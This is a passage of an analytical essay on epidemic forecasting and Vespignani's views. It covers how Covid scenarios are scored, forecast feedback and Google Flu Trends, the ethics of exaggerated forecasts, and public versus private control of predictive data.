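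A different scenario came close to what the government did. Schools stayed closed, while industry and shops reopened, followed by hotels and restaurants. In this scenario Rt, the average number of people each case infects at a given time, rose slightly above 1 over the summer, and so did the real figure. The foundation calls this the only May scenario that anyone can compare with events.

This is the right way to score a scenario, and it largely answers the objection. A modeller states the assumptions in advance, and others judge the result only if those assumptions come true. The weakness here is that the foundation itself picked the closest scenario afterwards. With enough scenarios, one will probably fit by luck, so modellers should also say beforehand how they will decide which one came true.

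A scenario's assumptions also matter. In one that the foundation prepared for April 2021, Rt rises to 1.25 and deaths pass 1,000 a day within a few months. Rt stayed below 1 until June or July, so the scenario's deaths could not be compared with the actual ones. Even if Rt had reached 1.25, a match would have confirmed only the calculation of deaths from Rt. A government deciding whether to open restaurants needs to know how that would affect Rt, which a scenario can't show if it assumes Rt in advance.

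The foundation doesn't always keep to its own rule. It concedes that nobody can prove its March 2020 projection for Lombardy, because a national lockdown intervened, but still calls the projection "reasonably correct". It also cites publication in leading journals as a sign that its estimates were credible. Reviewers can find faults in a method, but they can't check it against an epidemic that never happened. At the hearing, Vespignani defended the foundation as a first-rate institution with twenty years' experience of epidemics, though he also said he had worked with it.

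Maruotti, who had testified 19 days earlier, was much more critical of the foundation's role, but he did not attack its scenarios. He asked why Italy's national health institute had given the analysis to an outside body when it had its own excellent statisticians. He also objected to how officials used Rt. The estimate depended on the time between one person falling ill and the next, which researchers had measured in 90 pairs of people in Lombardy at the start of the pandemic and never updated. For Molise, a small southern region, the estimate once ranged from 0.5 to 2.5, so the epidemic there could have been dying out or growing fast.

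A model may still be sound if its scenario assumed open schools and the government kept them closed. But if the modellers are wrong about how quickly one person infects another, the model is flawed whatever the government does. Maruotti told the Senato della Repubblica inquiry that a model's results can be thrown away if its assumptions don't hold, which is too strict for assumptions like the one about schools.

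### Checking the excuse

If a modeller says a forecast missed because the public reacted to it, others can check whether people did react that way. The timing may rule it out. As an example of a bad prediction, Maruotti cited an expert who said at the end of July 2021 that Italy would have 30,000 cases in August. Cases stayed below 10,000. The wave was already peaking when the expert spoke, so the public's reaction to the warning could hardly have stopped its growth.

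The direction of the error also matters, because public caution can explain why an alarming forecast was too high but not why it was too low. For the autumn of 2020, the Bruno Kessler Foundation projected that Rt would not exceed 1.6, but in some regions it reached 2 in October. If fear had made people more careful, Rt would have been lower than projected.

Even if the timing and direction fit, the modeller needs evidence that behaviour changed after publication, and preferably that it changed less among people who hadn't seen the forecast. Election researchers can arrange that comparison, but epidemic modellers usually have only records of movement or contacts before and after publication.

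It also helps to compare the forecast with a simple baseline, as Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani did. This doesn't separate bad modelling from the public's reaction, but people have little reason to listen to a forecaster who regularly does worse than repeating the last observed figure.

Another approach is to test forecasts on a simulated epidemic, which they can't change. In *The RAPIDD Ebola Forecasting Challenge* (2018), Viboud, Sun and colleagues, including Vespignani, created an Ebola-like epidemic and asked research teams to predict 140 features of it from five points in time. They then compared eight ways of modelling it. The simulated people couldn't read the forecasts and react to them, so every error came from the modellers. But such a contest can't show how well anyone would predict the behaviour of a public that does read forecasts.

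Estimates of the present have a similar advantage, since publishing one can't change how many people are already infected. On 23 January 2020, the World Health Organization reported 571 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus. The next day Vespignani's team used cases among air travellers to estimate that there were more than 12,000. The team later estimated that there had been about 117,600 infections in Wuhan alone by 22 January. The first estimate was sound as a minimum, although both figures came from the same team and drew on travel data.

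The figures that modellers use to check a forecast can also change for reasons unrelated to the spread of disease. Italian regions faced tighter restrictions if too many of their hospital beds were full, and Maruotti said that Sicily increased its number of beds overnight. If 400 of 1,000 beds are occupied and a region declares another 250, occupancy falls from 40 to 32 per cent with the same number of patients. A forecast of 40 per cent would then look wrong, even though it was right about the number of patients. Later corrections can also change the figures, and Maruotti noted that the national health institute's files from 2020 and 2024 give different case numbers for the same days in 2020.

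### Errors that feedback does not excuse

The failure of Google Flu Trends had little to do with people reacting to a forecast. It used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Many people blamed its notorious overestimate in early 2013 on alarming news coverage, which might have led healthy people to search for symptoms, but the overestimates lasted far longer than one season's panic could explain.

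The developers had searched 50 million terms for the best match to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by chance. They had to discard searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Google also began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses to its users, which probably increased the flu searches the system was counting. This change in behaviour came from the redesigned search engine, not from the flu estimates.

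Google could also have corrected for these errors, because one week's error helped predict the next. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year had an average error 36 per cent smaller than Google's. Combining that projection with Google's estimates made the error 52 per cent smaller than Google's alone, so the searches did contain useful information.

Vespignani's first Zika simulation, in which 80 per cent of the population caught the virus, is an even clearer case. His team found the error in its own results, so the public had no chance to make the figure wrong by avoiding mosquitoes. Vespignani and Copioli call those results "a bust" and say that events in the following months confirmed the corrected estimates, though they give no figures for the comparison. The later check matters because Vespignani revised the model after seeing that its answer was too high.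 A modeller who stops making changes once the answer looks realistic may leave in two errors that cancel out, and only new data can reveal them.

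## Who should publish forecasts, and what do they owe the public?

Good forecasts can still do harm. In the 2009 essay, Vespignani raises three ethical problems with predicting a catastrophe. People adapt to a prediction once it is public. A prediction may suggest ways of controlling a crisis that favour some groups over others. A mistaken prediction may lead governments to impose costly or unethical controls that achieve nothing.

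He gives no example of an unfair strategy, but an engineering idea elsewhere in the essay comes close. When one part of a power grid fails, its load shifts to other parts and can make them fail too. A. E. Motter proposed limiting the damage by deliberately shutting down selected nodes. This is sensible engineering, but someone has to choose the nodes, and households that depend on them could lose their electricity to protect everyone else's.

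The essay also discusses travel restrictions, a likely example of a costly control with little benefit. Vespignani writes that travel restrictions alone can't contain a global epidemic unless they cut worldwide travel by at least 90%. A government that halved its air traffic because of a forecast would incur large costs for very little benefit. Sixteen years later, he told the Italian Senate inquiry that closing building sites and some factories had done little or nothing to slow Covid-19, and that closures hit poorer areas hardest.

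Better models would prevent some of these mistakes, but forecasters would still have to decide which number to publish when that choice affects how many people fall ill.

### An alarming number or an accurate one

In the invented town, 5,000 people fell ill when the agency forecast 10,000 cases, and 6,667 fell ill when it accurately forecast that number. If the disease kills one patient in a hundred, the accurate forecast leads to about 17 more deaths. Staying silent would be worse, because 10,000 people would then fall ill. It seems perverse for a health agency to let people die to protect its forecasting record.

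Philosophers have defended part of this reasoning. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that Imperial College's Covid-19 model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Such influence can make a model's predictions wrong, but the model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic. Imperial's report of 16 March 2020 predicted that Britain's health service would be overwhelmed within weeks without drastic action. White recounts in *How models change the world* that the government reversed its policy within days.

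A model can do good by helping to prevent deaths, but that doesn't mean modellers should choose their numbers for that purpose. Imperial's prediction was conditional on the government taking no drastic action, whereas the town's agency would be saying that it expected 10,000 cases when it expected 5,000.

Winsberg and Harvard objected in 2022 that using a model's influence to bring about chosen outcomes would be unjust and deceitful. As *Performative Paternalism* (2025) summarises their argument, scientists would impose their own values on society while appearing only to follow the science. Another paper, *Austinian model evaluation*, compares models that change the world to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performative utterances, such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one. The comparison helps to show where the deceit lies, because the town's residents would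 take the agency's 10,000 for a description of what it expected, whereas someone who hears a promise knows it is a promise.

There is also a practical objection to exaggerating, that people stop listening after false alarms. How much this matters depends on how quickly they stop. Suppose the agency announces 10,000 cases every winter, and the public's reaction halves each time the forecast proves too high. Then 5,000 people fall ill in the first winter, 7,500 in the second and 8,750 in the third, or 21,250 in all. If the agency had announced 6,667 each time and kept the public's trust, the total would have been 20,000. But if the reaction weakened by only a tenth each winter, exaggerating would still have led to fewer total cases after nine winters. In a once-in-a-century pandemic, the agency might expect the lost trust never to matter.

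So the case for honesty can't rest on trust alone. People use forecasts to make decisions that the agency knows nothing about. A shopkeeper may close for a month and lose the business, or a woman may put off visiting her dying father. Either might have accepted the risk if they had known that the agency expected half as many cases as it published. The agency counts the infections it prevented but not what its readers gave up, and those readers never got to weigh the two themselves.

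The agency could publish the alarming number honestly by saying that it expects 10,000 cases if nobody takes more care, and also giving a lower figure for what it thinks will happen. To calculate the lower figure, it would have to account for how readers react to the higher one. Vespignani's scenarios are conditional in this way, but he complained that people argue about the most frightening worst-case scenario and forget its purpose. The higher number might therefore cause as much alarm with the condition as without it, but readers could find out what it meant.

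Neither the essay nor the testimony settles whether a forecaster may choose a number for its effect. In his testimony to the Senato della Repubblica inquiry, Vespignani was clearer about false certainty, calling it a serious mistake to tell people that a mask would keep them from getting infected or that the vaccine was an invincible shield. Each measure only makes infection less likely, and several together can slow the virus. The same principle applies equally to alarming exaggerations, so it counts against the agency's 10,000, although he doesn't discuss such a case.

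He also thought a warning was little use to people who couldn't act on it. Italy's contact-tracing app could notify users that they might have been exposed to the virus. If they couldn't then use it to reach their doctor or book a test, he said, the app caused more anxiety than it relieved. Advice to avoid crowds, based on a forecast, has the same weakness for people who have to take a packed bus to work.

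### Who decides

Vespignani answers the charge that scientists impose their values by separating their role from that of politicians. Scientists tell politicians what may happen, and politicians decide what to do about it. A government might want to prevent every death it can, keep the hospitals from collapsing, or even put industry first. He told the inquiry that he would not argue about which goal to choose, because the choice belonged to the decision-makers. Which lockdown is best therefore depends on the goal they choose.

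He had an obvious interest in saying this to politicians investigating what had gone wrong, but he had said much the same in October 2020, well before the inquiry. According to FBK Magazine's *Modelli predittivi e scenari pandemici* (2020), he said on an online panel for Genoa's science festival that politicians should take responsibility for their choices and not blame science for the bad ones. In 2025 he described officials playing a kind of hide-and-seek, in which each preferred an unpopular decision to come from a higher level of government so that someone else would be blamed.

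The division is harder to keep in practice. On the same panel, Stefano Merler, who led the Bruno Kessler Foundation's epidemic modelling, called herd immunity unworkable because the number of deaths would become "unacceptable". A model that estimates deaths can't show how many are acceptable. Merler was more careful about lockdowns. He said his group's measurements showed that Italy's lockdown had worked, but that this didn't necessarily make another one the best choice.

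Vespignani also judged policy, telling the Senato della Repubblica inquiry that every country had waited too long. He had a reasonable defence, which was that Italy could probably have reopened much sooner if it had locked down nationally on 21 February. If he was right, delay was bad for both health and the economy, and a politician who cared about either should have acted earlier. But the argument depends on the forecast being right, and officials who doubted it would have weighed the certain harm of a lockdown against an uncertain benefit.

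Scientists can also steer a decision by choosing which options to model. If they compare closing every school with closing none, a minister may never consider closing only the universities. In Vespignani's account, politicians set the goals that the scenarios are meant to meet. That helps only if they set them before the modellers start work. It would also help if the public could see what the politicians had asked for.

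### One voice

Vespignani complained that during the pandemic the Italian newspapers gave somebody two pages every day to present his own calculations. Some of these calculations were wrong, and others rested on unreasonable assumptions. He wants countries to have national pandemic services that issue one coherent bulletin, as weather services do. In what he called his "fantasy", a national prediction centre would advise a task force whose members had trained together for ten years before anyone needed them. Politicians would already know whom to ask, as they do when there is an earthquake, and the forecasters wouldn't be competing to appear on television.

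Vespignani blamed his own profession for much of the confusion. He said he had seen a great deal of arrogance, and that specialists in other subjects had suddenly started making epidemic forecasts. He thought scientists with unusual views should be free to express them, but should begin by saying that "99 per cent of my colleagues" think otherwise. In his view, journalists made matters worse by looking for someone to contradict each expert. If a programme invites one guest from the 99 per cent and one from the remaining 1 per cent, it looks to viewers as if scientists are evenly split.

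Vespignani's history of the outbreak gives a reason to be wary of a single message. Early in 2020, countries everywhere restricted testing to people who had been to China or been in contact with someone who had. The message was coherent, but Vespignani thinks the restriction was possibly one of the key mistakes of that period. He and other modellers were arguing that American doctors should test every patient with atypical pneumonia. Senator Lisei, the inquiry's president, said that the Italian task force still wrote in its minutes for 6 February that the virus wasn't circulating in Europe. Vespignani replied that there were scientific signs that it was.

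A national centre staffed by people like him might have got both questions right, but any mistakes it made would also have had more influence. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a model's power to change what it describes depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. A trusted national bulletin would reach more people than a newspaper page, and more of them would believe it. Those are reasons to have one, but they also mean that if it wrongly forecast a mild winter, people across the country could relax their precautions.

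Vespignani's test for judging dissenters is less useful at the start of an epidemic. He advised politicians to look for a large body of published research, and said that a claim he couldn't get through peer review would remain only his opinion. That is good advice after two years of a pandemic. In the first weeks, which he compares to the fog of war, there may be few papers, and the scientist with an unusual warning may be the first to have noticed something.

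A national centre can make its disagreements public. An Italian one could combine its forecasts but leave the separate ones visible, as in the American arrangement Vespignani described, and publish a short explanation from any group whose forecast was far from the rest. It should also keep a record of which groups turned out to be right, because without one the public can't tell whether a dissenting group has expertise that others have overlooked.

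### Forecasts that the public never sees

The town's forecast of 10,000 cases would have been exactly right if it had stayed secret, but a secret forecast is useful only to the people who have seen it.

Vespignani didn't address secrecy when it came up at the hearing. Lisei said that the minutes of Italy's scientific committee for 4 March 2020 mentioned a pandemic plan that had to remain secret. He then asked whether the plan had to be invented from scratch. Vespignani explained how countries turn general guidance into a plan, and added that plans shouldn't be left in drawers because officials need constant practice in using them. His reason supports circulating a plan among officials, but not necessarily making it public.

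According to one reviewer, the 2019 book ends by warning of a world moving at two speeds, in which only some governments can predict what is coming. Those with predictive power won't want to admit it. The book compares this with nuclear research, which national and international agencies supervised. Private technology companies now control a revolution that Vespignani considers just as important, and they own both the science and its "plutonium", the data. He sees publicly funded university laboratories as the only current check on these companies, because the laboratories can show everyone what such methods can do. But the companies release data to them only a little at a time.

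The comparison captures the problem of who controls the raw material, but data differ from plutonium in ways that matter for regulation. Anyone who obtains a database can easily copy it, so inspectors can't track it by weighing a stockpile. The data also describe people, who could have a legal say in how others use that information. And nuclear supervision didn't require governments to publish everything they knew, so an agency modelled on it might also keep predictions from the public.

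Other Italian scientists share the concern about private control. Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026) discusses the concentration of economic and scientific power in large technology companies and collects proposals for restoring the balance with public research.

In their book proposal, Vespignani and Copioli show how the same prediction can protect people or control them. In 2016, researchers at Baidu announced a system that could predict large gatherings. The authorities could publish its warnings so that people could stay away and avoid a crush, or they could keep the warnings to themselves and have police waiting when a protest began. The system's short warning time supposedly made it unsuitable for that purpose, but Vespignani and Copioli ask who could guarantee that the authorities would never use it that way.

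Their other main example is Cambridge Analytica, which they say used the Facebook accounts of 50 million Americans to work out which party people were likely to favour. They offer no evidence that its targeted messages changed anyone's vote, and nobody has reliably measured the effect. Working out which party someone favours is much easier than persuading them to switch. Profiling voters in secret is objectionable even if the persuasion failed, because voters who don't know about the profile can't challenge it or allow for it when they read the messages.

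Vespignani and Copioli's remedy is mostly awareness. They want people to understand what these "artificial seers" can do and how society should regulate them. Awareness may not be enough for someone who knows that a company is collecting her data but needs a phone for work.

In November 2023, according to the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, Vespignani gave *La Stampa* an interview about the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence. He gave AI one sentence in his opening statement to the parliamentary inquiry in 2025, saying that modellers had already used it during the pandemic and listing it alongside statistical models, simulations of individual people and hybrids of all of these. He later said that it made no sense to treat any technology as a magic wand in a pandemic.

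Predictive algorithms are less concentrated than Vespignani feared. By late 2026, capable machine forecasters had spread well beyond a few companies, and anyone could download AI models only months behind the best. The same isn't true of the data, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the search histories or movements of millions of people.
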